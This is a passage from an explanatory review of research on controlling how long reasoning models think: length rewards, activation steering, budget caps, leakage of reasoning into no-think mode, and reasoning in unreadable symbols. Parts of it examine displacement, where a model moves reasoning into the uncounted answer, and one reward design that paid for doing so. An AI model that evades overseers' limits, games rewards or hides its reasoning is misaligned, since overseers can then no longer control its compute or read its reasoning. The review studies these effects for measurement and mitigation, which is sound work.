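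The training also had an unwanted effect. The model shortened its trace but continued reasoning in the answer, which is an example of displacement. Many of the low-effort examples already showed this pattern because their traces had been cut so heavily, and reinforcement learning strengthened it until the total number of tokens rose. He and colleagues responded by adding a reward of 0.5 for answers free of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me think", and a penalty of 0.5 for answers containing any. Answers became short again, but the penalty applies only to particular phrases, so a model could in principle keep reasoning in its answer without them.

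### Does a model plan its length in advance?

Training can tie length to an instruction only if something inside the model affects length early on. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it, and used them to fit a linear predictor of how many reasoning tokens would follow. On mathematics questions not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for several models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

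This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen a length. One model's correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in length unexplained. The questions also ranged from easy to hard, so the predictor may only be detecting how hard a question looks.

Sheng and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see what would happen. They averaged them over the easiest questions and over each harder level, and subtracted the first average from the others. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew with difficulty. They took the average of the four, $\mathbf{r}$, and added a multiple of it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ while the model worked:

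$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\lambda\,\mathbf{r}$$

Negative values of $\lambda$ shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Positive values lengthened the reasoning and sometimes raised accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 61.3% to 67.1%, though larger values brought no further gain and could reduce accuracy. Adjusting $\lambda$ worked at least partly by changing the score of the marker that closes the reasoning. Negative values raised that score, which made the reasoning more likely to end early.

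The direction therefore affects length rather than just correlating with it. "Planning" may still be too strong, since an internal estimate of difficulty that makes the closing marker more or less likely would produce the same results. Either way, an overseer could have the serving software estimate how many tokens a question will take before the model starts on it. The software could also apply a negative push on easy questions, where Sheng and colleagues cut many tokens without reducing accuracy. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen family, so other families may behave differently.

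A push of this kind makes reasoning shorter or longer but does not aim at a number of tokens. Budget guidance does, by repeating the prediction as the model writes. A small separate predictor estimates how likely the reasoning is to end within the remaining budget after each possible next token, and the software multiplies the model's own probabilities by these estimates:

$$P(\text{token}\mid\text{within budget})\ \propto\ P(\text{token})\times P(\text{within budget}\mid\text{token})$$

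Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "Therefore" 0.4, and the predictor estimates the chance of finishing within the remaining 200 tokens at 0.2 after "Wait" and 0.7 after "Therefore". The products are 0.12 and 0.28, which normalize to adjusted probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. With thousands of tokens left, the two estimates would be nearly equal, and the model's original probabilities would barely change. The adjustment therefore favors finishing more strongly as the budget runs down, and the deployer can change the budget without retraining the model. But how well the method works depends on the predictor, and a response can still exceed the budget.

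### Shortening a model with one fixed limit

A simpler kind of training uses one limit and no length term in the reward. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stated a token limit in the prompt, cut off every training response at that limit, and gave a reward of 1 if the remaining text contained the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Hou and colleagues used the method to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with limits of 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 tokens. Its average response on four sets of mathematics problems fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. For the much larger QwQ-32B, length fell from 8,763 to 4,494 tokens and accuracy from 85.6% to 82.4%.

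Neither model kept to the last token limit it was trained with. In tests that allowed about 32,000 tokens, QwQ-32B averaged 2,162 tokens on MATH-500 but 7,631 on AIME, nearly four times that limit. Hou and colleagues take this as a good sign, because the model could still reason at length on hard problems. However, its accuracy on AIME had fallen from 78.8% to 72.5%.

### Budget internalization

Developers often cap the length of training responses because long ones are expensive to generate, even when they don't want to shorten the model's reasoning. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a cap changes how the model behaves after training. They trained three small open models on mathematics, each with two different caps, and rewarded only correct answers that arrived before the cap. They tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and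 2025 with much larger limits. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, and differences are in percentage points.

| Model and training cap | Accuracy against the original model at the cap | Accuracy against the original model at the largest limit | Average length at the largest limit | Original model's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 4,970 | 27,320 |
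| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 6,220 | 27,320 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 1,050 | 6,850 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 1,900 | 6,850 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 1,010 | 6,110 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 1,970 | 6,110 |

In all 18 training runs, the trained model did better than the original at the cap and worse at the largest limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two models. When the limit is raised, the original model writes more and improves, while the trained one barely changes. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization.

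A developer who tested only at 4,000 tokens would conclude that training had greatly improved Qwen, but a deployer who then raised the limit to 64,000 would get a worse model than the one the developer started with. The lengths Qwen learned only roughly matched the caps. It averaged somewhat more than its 4,000-token cap and somewhat less than its 8,000-token cap.

Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the training with Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzles and reasoning problems, so it does not come only from training on mathematics. On AIME, Qwen trained with a 4,000-token cap was 31.1 points ahead at the cap and 25.0 behind at 64,000 tokens. Gemma went from 21.7 points ahead to 15.0 behind. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap and was 10.6 behind at 64,000, so a model can lose the benefit of longer reasoning without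 gaining much at the cap.

The models also reasoned more briefly on subjects they had not trained on, where the shorter reasoning did less harm. The table shows results for Qwen after training on mathematics with an 8,000-token cap, tested with a limit of 64,000.

| Test | Accuracy against the original model | Average length | Original model's average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | −2.2 | 4,560 | 11,150 |
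| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | −1.0 | 8,310 | 38,320 |

This would be a good trade-off for a deployer with science and programming questions. The 4,000-token cap lowered scores more, by about nine points on each test. With the 2,000-token cap, Nemotron scored 4.0 points higher on GPQA after training. Whether internalization matters therefore depends on how much the original model's extra tokens helped. They helped it solve more problems on AIME, but most of them apparently didn't on GPQA.

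### Forcing an answer and forcing more reasoning

Part of the trained models' advantage at low token limits may come from finishing within them. On AIME, every response from the original Qwen was unfinished at 4,000 tokens, so Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing to get answers from it.

Forcing the original model to answer at 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on AIME. So on GPQA's science questions, the model had often reasoned enough to answer correctly but hadn't stopped. On AIME, forcing an answer recovered only about a quarter of the 34.8 points gained by training, so the trained model had also learned to make more progress within 4,000 tokens.

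Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to make the model trained with a 4,000-token cap reason for longer. They deleted its answer and the marker that closed its reasoning, added the word "Wait", and let it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that stopping early is only part of the problem.

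This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model never reasoned for nearly as long as the original. Even with four chances to continue, it added only about 2,600 tokens on AIME, for a total of perhaps 7,600, while the original used more than 27,000. The test shows that a simple prompt cannot restore long reasoning, since the model soon stops again. It doesn't show what the model would do with 20,000 more tokens of real work.

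Stating a budget in the prompt did not restore control either. When Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the original Qwen a budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, its average length fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 in both cases. They then trained new models with the budget stated in every prompt. The model trained with a 4,000-token budget averaged 2,500 tokens and 38.3% accuracy when the prompt stated that budget, and 5,600 tokens and 52.2% accuracy when the prompt stated none.

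The second length is more informative, because a model that had learned to be brief only when asked should have returned to something like the original 27,300 tokens once the statement was removed. Every prompt in this model's training contained the same number, so nothing in the training distinguished writing about 4,000 tokens when asked from always writing about 4,000 tokens. L1's training prompts contained thousands of different numbers, and it had to use them to earn its reward.

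### Which changes to training reduce the effect

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen with an 8,000-token cap and changed one part of the training at a time. The original model scored 9.2% on AIME with 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000. The table shows how much each retrained model's scores differed from these.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
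| Standard reinforcement learning | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Unfinished responses left out | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers to unfinished responses | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak tie to the original model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Strong tie to the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |

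Each version had only one training run, and the margin of error on a single score is often about ten points. The differences between −19 and −29 are therefore weak evidence that the versions differ, but those between −22 and −2 are large enough to take seriously.

Training on easier problems helps because fewer responses reach the 8,000-token cap. The original Qwen left 24% of GSM8K problems unfinished at that length, compared with 79% of the standard training problems and 99% of the harder set. An unfinished response scores zero even if the reasoning was going well, so training on hard problems makes long reasoning less likely. Excluding unfinished responses from the calculation removes that penalty but doesn't solve the problem, presumably because the successes the model learns from are still all short.

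Forcing answers during training almost eliminated the loss at 64,000 tokens. The software closed each unfinished trace and gave the model up to 120 tokens to answer, so a long trace could still earn a reward. This also removed the pressure on the model to finish by itself, which would explain why the gain at 8,000 tokens disappeared.

Dividing by a fixed number instead of by response length made almost no difference here, even though Tang and colleagues had found that a similar choice decided whether traces grew during training. A separate penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the original model. Strengthening this penalty preserved more of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost nearly half of the gain at 8,000.

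Zavidnyi and colleagues then dropped reinforcement learning and trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. They trained one version on solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. They trained another on longer attempts that they had cut off at 4,096 tokens and finished with a forced answer, keeping only the correct ones. At 64,000 tokens, the first version scored 4.3 points above the original model, a difference that may be due to chance, and the second scored 38.4 points below it.

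All the examples in both versions were short, so brevity alone can't be the cause. The cut-off attempts taught the model to stop mid-reasoning and answer anyway. He et al. built their low and medium examples similarly, which may be why using too many of them also shortened the model's reasoning in high mode.

No version kept both the full gain at the cap and the original accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues have tested only small models so far. They suggest training with several caps, telling the model how many tokens it can use, and keeping long successful responses in the training data.

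The milder losses in ThinkPrune suggest another precaution, which is to monitor accuracy during training. Hou and colleagues tested their models on older AIME problems as they trained and rejected any version whose accuracy had fallen by more than a tenth. Zavidnyi and colleagues instead chose the versions that did best within the cap, which does not protect against losses above it.

### An adjustable control or a fixed habit

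Training produces an adjustable control when the budget varies during training and the reward depends on that budget. L1 and the three modes of ThinkDial write more reasoning when the prompt asks for more. Training under one fixed cap does not produce this control. After standard training with an 8,000-token cap, Qwen scored 56.5% on AIME whether it was allowed 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens.

Even the adjustable kind works only within the range the model practised. Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 on budgets below 4,000 tokens and tested none above 3,600, so their results give no reason to expect that it would reason usefully for 20,000 tokens on request. L1 may have learned a fixed upper limit while learning to adjust its length below that limit.

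None of these methods guarantees a maximum length. The rewards discourage overruns, but a correct response that runs over can still score better than a wrong one that stays within the budget. Models trained this way stay close enough to the requested length on mathematics for planning average costs, but they miss it by too much on other subjects to guarantee how long a single reply will take.

A reward that counts tokens in the whole response, like L1's, at least removes the benefit of moving reasoning from the trace to the answer. But He et al. also counted the whole response and still needed a separate penalty to stop this shift. None of these rewards counts tokens across the many calls an agent makes.

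A model's general tendency to write less and its ability to hit a particular length differ most in how durable they are. The tendency to write less carried over from mathematics to science and programming, and it persisted when the researchers removed the stated budget or urged the model to continue. The ability to hit a particular length carried over much less well. An overseer who takes over a trained model is therefore more likely to get one that writes less than one that keeps to a budget.

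The choice of training cap is also hard to undo. If a model reasons at length, a deployer can enforce a shorter limit later, but nobody has shown a setting or prompt that restores the accuracy a model lost by learning to keep to a short limit. A developer who may need longer reasoning later should keep a copy of the model from before the capped training, and test the new model's accuracy and reasoning length at several limits before replacing the old one.

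## When the reasoning continues somewhere else

When a limit shortens the reasoning trace, some of the reasoning may move to the answer, to later calls to the model, or to computation that leaves no readable text. This displacement weakens the limit because the measured reduction in reasoning is larger than the real one. It has three possible causes, and each requires different evidence.

One reason a model may keep reasoning in no-think mode, when the overseer has told it not to reason at length, is that its two modes are not fully separated. Both use the same network, so habits from one can carry over into the other. Researchers can show this by training two models from the same starting point, teaching only one to think at length, and comparing how much each reasons in no-think mode.

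Training will also reinforce displacement if reasoning in the answer makes a correct result more likely and the developer rewards correct results. Evidence of this would be displacement that grows during training and shrinks when the developer changes the reward.

Deliberate evasion would mean that the model recognises the limit and moves its reasoning to get around it. To test for this, researchers could tell the model in some runs that the limit covers only the trace, and in others that it covers the answer too, while keeping everything else the same. If the reasoning moved to whichever part was uncounted, even where training had never rewarded this, evasion would be a plausible explanation. All three causes produce long answers, so a long answer is not evidence of intent.

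### What no-think mode switches off

Hybrid models combine a thinking mode and a no-think mode in one network. In the Qwen3 family, turning thinking off adds an empty thinking trace to the prompt: the opening marker, a blank line, the closing marker and another blank line. The model then starts its answer as though it had already finished thinking, but it can still reason in the answer itself.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The table gives the average tokens per response.

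| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,394 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |

On AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote 36% as much text in no-think mode as in thinking mode, but used only 1.5% as many reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" (184 across all responses, compared with 12,184). Most of the no-think text was therefore probably orderly working, without the exploring and backtracking typical of a reasoning trace.

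Wang and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B check the no-think responses of three Qwen3 models for reasoning, and it found some in 92% to 100% of the responses. These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because the test counts an ordinary worked solution as reasoning, and the prompt in the paper's printed example asks the model to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also weaker than Qwen3-8B, so its responses can't establish what Qwen3-8B would have written if it had never learned to think.

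In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B only on direct answers and another on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning, then tested both with thinking turned off.

| Test | Direct answers only: tokens | Direct answers only: accuracy | Mixed training: tokens | Mixed training: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 430 | 53.1% | 2,971 | 77.4% |
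| AIME 2024 | 583 | 2.3% | 854 | 5.0% |

Both versions learned by imitating examples, with no reward that could have favoured moving the reasoning elsewhere, so the MATH-500 result is good evidence of incomplete separation. But the effect was very uneven, as the mixed version used 64,622 reflection words on MATH-500 and only one on AIME.

The separation can be weak because few attention heads maintain it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, examined these heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, in Qwen3 models. About 90% of the heads gave the empty trace less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%. The researchers then prevented the 5% of heads that attended most to the empty trace from reading it. This moved Qwen3-8B's internal activity 78% of the way from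 its no-think state to its thinking state, while blocking a random 5% of heads moved it only 3%.

Telling a model that it has finished thinking doesn't reliably stop its reasoning either. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a sentence saying this and sampled 256 responses to each problem. The model resumed its reasoning in 9.4% of responses on MATH-500 and 42.6% on AIME 2024. It solved 73.3% of the AIME problems at least once, but only 46.7% when the researchers excluded responses with resumed reasoning. Part of that drop comes from counting fewer attempts, though the resumed reasoning probably also helped the model solve some problems.

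Newer models also write at length with thinking off. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averaged 1,664 tokens on MATH-500 in no-think mode, compared with 8,003 reasoning tokens in thinking mode. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Lei, Lin and colleagues tested six widely used models and had GPT-5.5 check whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of inference. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included such a step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the models, these steps were least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones. A single equation counts as a step, so the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much the model reasoned.

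### Training in no-think mode brings the thinking back

Developers often train hybrid models further in no-think mode to get better answers without long reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They tested the models in no-think mode on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response.

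| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reflection words before | Reflection words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 | 7,200 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 | 6,300 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 | 4,700 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

In no-think mode, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but its responses also grew to 2.7 times their former length. A developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model had become much better at answering directly. Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage, because the model in no-think mode again behaves as it does in thinking mode. The return was only partial, since the original models in thinking mode wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 reflection words per response, and the 8B model scored 0.74.

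The researchers then amplified the effect of training by multiplying the change in each of the 8B model's weights by factors that reached at least 3 and adding the result to the original weights. Accuracy peaked at 0.72, below the original model's 0.74 in thinking mode. At a factor of 3, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning trace, although no trace was open. The original model had never written this marker in 1,260 no-think responses. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through a response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. Training had apparently pushed the model towards its existing way of thinking rather than a new way of answering.

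### Does the improvement depend on the renewed thinking?

Training could produce both longer responses and higher accuracy without one causing the other. To test this, researchers have to change how much a model thinks while keeping its weights fixed.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, used activation steering, adding a direction to a model's activations as Sheng and colleagues did to change the length of a trace. They averaged the original model's activations at its 20th layer over its thinking responses and subtracted the average over its no-think responses. This difference, $v$, points from no-think towards thinking. They then added multiples of $v$ at each token during no-think generation.

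The study covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, with 16 responses to each of 120 competition problems. Steering the original models to add thinking-like activity, with no further training, produced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain that the best trained version achieved.

That doesn't prove that the trained models relied on it, so Liu and Honavar also steered in reverse. They measured how far training had moved each model along $v$ and subtracted exactly that amount. If training had moved a model 60% of the way towards thinking, they subtracted $0.6v$. The share of the gain that disappears is the leakage ratio:

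$$\lambda=\frac{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy after reverse steering}}{\text{accuracy after training}-\text{accuracy before training}}$$

Suppose training raises accuracy from 30% to 50% and reverse steering lowers it to 40%. The ratio is then 10/20, or 50%.

In the real models, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. It was near 50% for reinforcement learning and near 60% for models trained to imitate long reasoning traces. The highest figure came from a version of Qwen3-8B trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Leakage is unsurprising when a model learns to imitate traces in no-think mode, since the examples themselves contain reasoning. Reinforcement learning is the more informative case because the model had no traces to copy.

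The range covers only the nine trained versions, of the fifteen examined, that had both improved and moved towards thinking, so it is not an estimate for no-think training in general.

Reverse steering might lower accuracy simply by disrupting the network, and it did make the models repeat themselves more. Liu and Honavar ran several checks:

- Steering by the same amount in a random direction left accuracy almost unchanged.
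- So did steering along a reference direction, which points from no-think responses towards the clean solutions that models write after thinking. The effect was therefore specific to deliberation and did not come from a general shift towards better-written answers.
- Two versions had lost accuracy in training and moved away from thinking. Undoing their movement meant adding $v$, and their accuracy rose. Mere disruption should have lowered it.
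- Most of the accuracy loss remained among responses that ended normally, so repetition explains little of it.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by a different method, activation patching. While their trained Qwen3-8B wrote an answer, a copy of the original model processed the same tokens. At nearly every layer, they replaced the trained model's activations with the original's along the eight dimensions, out of thousands, that best separated the two modes.

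Each model answered the 90 problems twice. The original model got 34 of its 180 responses right, and the trained model got 74. With patching, the trained model got 44 right, so the patch removed 30 of the 40 extra correct answers, or 75% of the gain. Patching also shortened responses from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Patching the eight dimensions in which no-think activity varied most removed 22% of the gain, while patching eight random ones increased it by 3%. Giving the original model the trained model's values in the thinking-related dimensions reproduced half of the gain.

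The 75% is approximate because it comes from so few responses. The studies also disagree about how much of the effect a single direction explains. It accounted for about half of the gain in Liu and Honavar's experiments, but only 22% in Zhu and colleagues' patching. One likely reason is that Liu and Honavar compared different texts written in each mode, so their direction also reflects the style and content of thinking. Zhu and colleagues compared the same text after two different prompts, which isolates the mode but leaves out those other differences.

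Both studies leave part of the improvement unexplained, and Liu and Honavar warn against treating the remainder as new skill, since a single direction may miss some leakage. Users still get more correct answers. The change may even be efficient, because a trained model that reasons in 7,200 tokens uses less compute than the original, which takes 16,000 or more. But users who chose no-think mode for short responses now get longer ones.

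### Why the training signal favours leakage

Zhu and colleagues' reward has no term for thinking, so they looked for the pressure in the training signal. They sampled 20 responses from the original Qwen3-8B to each of 256 questions and divided them into groups of five. If only one response in a group is correct, training gives it a weight, called its advantage, of +1.79 and gives each wrong response −0.45.

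They then scored how thinking-like each response was by measuring how much more probable its text was under the original model after a thinking prompt than after a no-think prompt. Correct responses were more thinking-like than wrong responses to the same question. When only one of the five responses was correct, correct responses scored higher than a randomly drawn response 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones did. With two to four correct, the gap was 1.6 to 2.5 points.

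These differences are small, but training applies them many times. A single update with the real advantages moved the model's activations 0.75% of the distance from no-think to thinking. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved 0.22% the other way. When they gave every response the same weight, the activations barely moved. The shift toward thinking therefore came from which responses were correct. Reasoning in the answer helps the model get the problem right, and the reward doesn't penalize it.

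Some developers have accidentally rewarded displacement much more directly. To teach a model when thinking is unnecessary, they give a correct no-think answer more reward than a correct answer with thinking. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined one such model, AutoThink. The training software classified a response as no-think if it began with the marker that closes the trace. A model could therefore close its trace immediately, reason at length in the answer, and still receive the higher reward. On AIME 2024, AutoThink's supposed no-think responses averaged 10,845 tokens after the first stage of training, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses.

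Other developers use displacement on purpose. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the sentence saying it had finished thinking, and penalised length only when the model was answering accurately enough. The trained model resumed reasoning in 81.5% of its responses on AIME but only 0.3% on GSM8K, the grade-school set. This is a sensible way to allocate tokens, but it means the sentence no longer limits reasoning on hard problems. The model still averaged 11,281 tokens on AIME, not far below the 13,188 the original model used when thinking normally.

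Models ignore the instruction most often on the problems where reasoning helps most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can judge difficulty, which it could do without recognising a limit and trying to escape it. A learned habit of writing more on harder problems would produce the same pattern. None of these four studies of no-think training varied what the researchers told the model about the counting, so they neither support nor rule out deliberate evasion.

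### Limiting the answer as well as the trace

A separate limit on the answer works well when every answer is short. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models that think before judging other models' responses. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter version always used fewer than 100 tokens to state its verdict after thinking. The researchers could therefore set a small separate limit for the verdict that left no room for further reasoning.

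Mathematical solutions vary far more in length, so a single limit works badly. A plain solution to a hard problem can be longer than a full reasoning trace for an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a limit for each question during training. They had the model answer the question several times with thinking, then doubled the average length of the solutions that followed the reasoning trace. If those solutions average 400 tokens, a no-think response may use 800. A correct no-think response within the limit earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and any over the limit loses 2, even if it is correct. A correct response with thinking earns 1, so training still rewards the model for thinking openly when it needs to.

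Token use fell by about half compared with the starting models, and accuracy rose. By the researchers' measure, fewer than 10% of no-think responses on any test still contained displaced reasoning. The method assumes that the text after a trace contains no reasoning. The experience of He and colleagues with ThinkDial shows that this assumption can fail, in which case the limit becomes too generous. The limit also applies only in training, so a deployer who needs a guarantee must still cap the total output.

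Suppressing the displaced reasoning can reduce accuracy. Lei and colleagues turned thinking off and told models to give only the answer. Among the five models whose thinking they could fully disable, the share of responses to open-ended questions that contained only an answer rose from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Models complied more often when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. An overseer who wants short answers may therefore do better to change the form of the question than to repeat the instruction.

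Even a strict limit on each answer does not limit an agent's whole task, because the agent can make more calls. GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls with reasoning set to "none" as it did at low effort.

### Separate components for each mode

Developers can also try to separate the modes more cleanly in training. Wang and colleagues found that training worked better when it used more examples, included more direct answers, and taught long reasoning first, then both modes together. Their recipe cut no-think responses on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

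On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the same recipe cut responses from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The removed reasoning had evidently been helping the model answer those questions.

Several of the same researchers then changed the network itself in *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes it. *Path-Lock Expert* gives every layer two copies of the feed-forward part, one for thinking and one for answering directly. The user's choice of mode selects one copy for the whole response. In training, thinking examples change only the thinking copy, and direct answers change only the other. Both modes still share the attention part.

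The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in this form on 27,000 examples of each kind and compared it with an ordinary network trained to do the same. The table shows results in no-think mode.

| Test | Ordinary: tokens | Ordinary: accuracy | Separate parts: tokens | Separate parts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8,665 | 35.3% | 4,101 | 44.7% |
| MATH-500 | 1,040 | 83.3% | 702 | 82.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2,514 | 46.0% | 736 | 45.9% |

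Reflection words on AIME fell from 6.01 per answer to 0.35. Responses were shorter, but accuracy in thinking mode was about the same, at 61.3% against 60.0%. The shorter responses from the 2025 recipe on MMLU-STEM, by contrast, were less accurate.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear. On GPQA Diamond, separate parts removed the reflection words but lengthened the average response from 2,910 tokens to 3,857, with accuracy unchanged at 30%. An overseer who counted only words like "wait" would think the leak had stopped. On MMLU-STEM, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 92.2%, but the comparison model's scores there and on MATH-500 match those in the 2025 paper, which used training data from a different collection. Some of that improvement may therefore come from better examples rather than the new design.

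The design needs about 1.67 times as many parameters as a single model, so it uses more memory, although the computation per token stays the same. It also requires retraining, so a deployer cannot add it as a setting. 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer. Models that started with stronger reasoning habits still had more leakage after the change, which the researchers attribute to the shared attention. Zhu and colleagues' finding that a few attention heads account for much of the difference between the modes supports that explanation.

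### Reasoning without readable words

All of these measures assume that the model reasons in ordinary text. *Thinking Without Words* replaces that text with at most 128 symbols, drawn from a set of 64 that had no meaning before training. To give them meaning, the researchers showed the model a question, a written chain of reasoning, a string of symbols and the answer, but kept it from using the written reasoning directly when producing the answer, so anything useful in that reasoning had to pass through the symbols. The model then learned to produce symbols from the question alone, and reinforcement learning improved the results.

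| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning in words: tokens | Reasoning in words: accuracy | Abstract symbols: tokens | Abstract symbols: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,671 | 92.6% | 144 | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,382 | 51.5% | 174 | 50.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,343 | 25.6% | 3,438 | 24.4% |

These token counts include the answer. On MATH-500, the model reached almost the same accuracy with less than a tenth of the tokens, so a 200-token limit that would severely impair a model reasoning in words would hardly affect this one.

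The AIME result differs because the abstract trace can't exceed 128 symbols, while the answer averages about 3,300 tokens. The cap did not necessarily push text into the answer, since the untrained model already wrote 3,981 tokens on these problems with thinking off. But an overseer who counted only the trace would miss at least 96% of what the model wrote.

The symbols carry information. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model. A model trained instead with meaningless pause tokens before its answer scored 78.6%, so extra tokens alone were not enough. A reader can recover very little from the symbols, though. Each one distinguishes 64 possibilities, or 6 bits, so a full trace of 128 symbols records at most 768 bits, the equivalent of 96 characters of plain text. The model can use more information than that, because attention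 also gives it access to the internal values it computed at each position.

Other methods leave even fewer written tokens to count. Stepwise internalization gradually removes the written steps from the training examples, so that the network learns to do more of the reasoning internally. In the same tests, Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, compared with 89.8% and 1,522 tokens for a model trained on the full written steps. Another method, Coconut, replaces some written steps with vectors, long lists of numbers that the network feeds back into itself without choosing a token.

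A deployer can still limit models that reason in abstract symbols by counting passes through the network, since each symbol takes one pass, just as a word does. With Coconut, the serving software would have to count the passes directly because some produce no token. Limiting passes would limit computation, but it wouldn't set a stable limit on thinking, because training can change how much a model accomplishes in each pass.

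## What changes when a model thinks for longer or shorter

Changing how long a model thinks may affect both its accuracy and its conduct, such as whether it obeys the law or falls for a misleading source. Accuracy and conduct need separate tests, because longer thinking could make a model better at a task it should have refused.

### Comparing a model with itself

To measure the effect of longer thinking, researchers have to run one model on the same tasks at different thinking settings. Comparing different models can suggest the opposite effect, as Ding, Zhai and colleagues found in *TuringSpace* (2026). They built 125 puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a web page, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles.

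The researchers ran four models at every effort level. Between the lowest and highest levels, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 28.8% to 52.8% for GPT-6 Sol, and from 67.2% to 83.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level.

They then compared ten models, nearly all at medium effort. Models that thought more tended to solve fewer puzzles, with a correlation of −0.75. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% with an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 solved 32.0% with 24,015. These models differ in much more than how long they think, so the comparison doesn't show that Kimi K3 would improve by thinking less. A strong model may need fewer written steps because it gets more done in each pass through the network.

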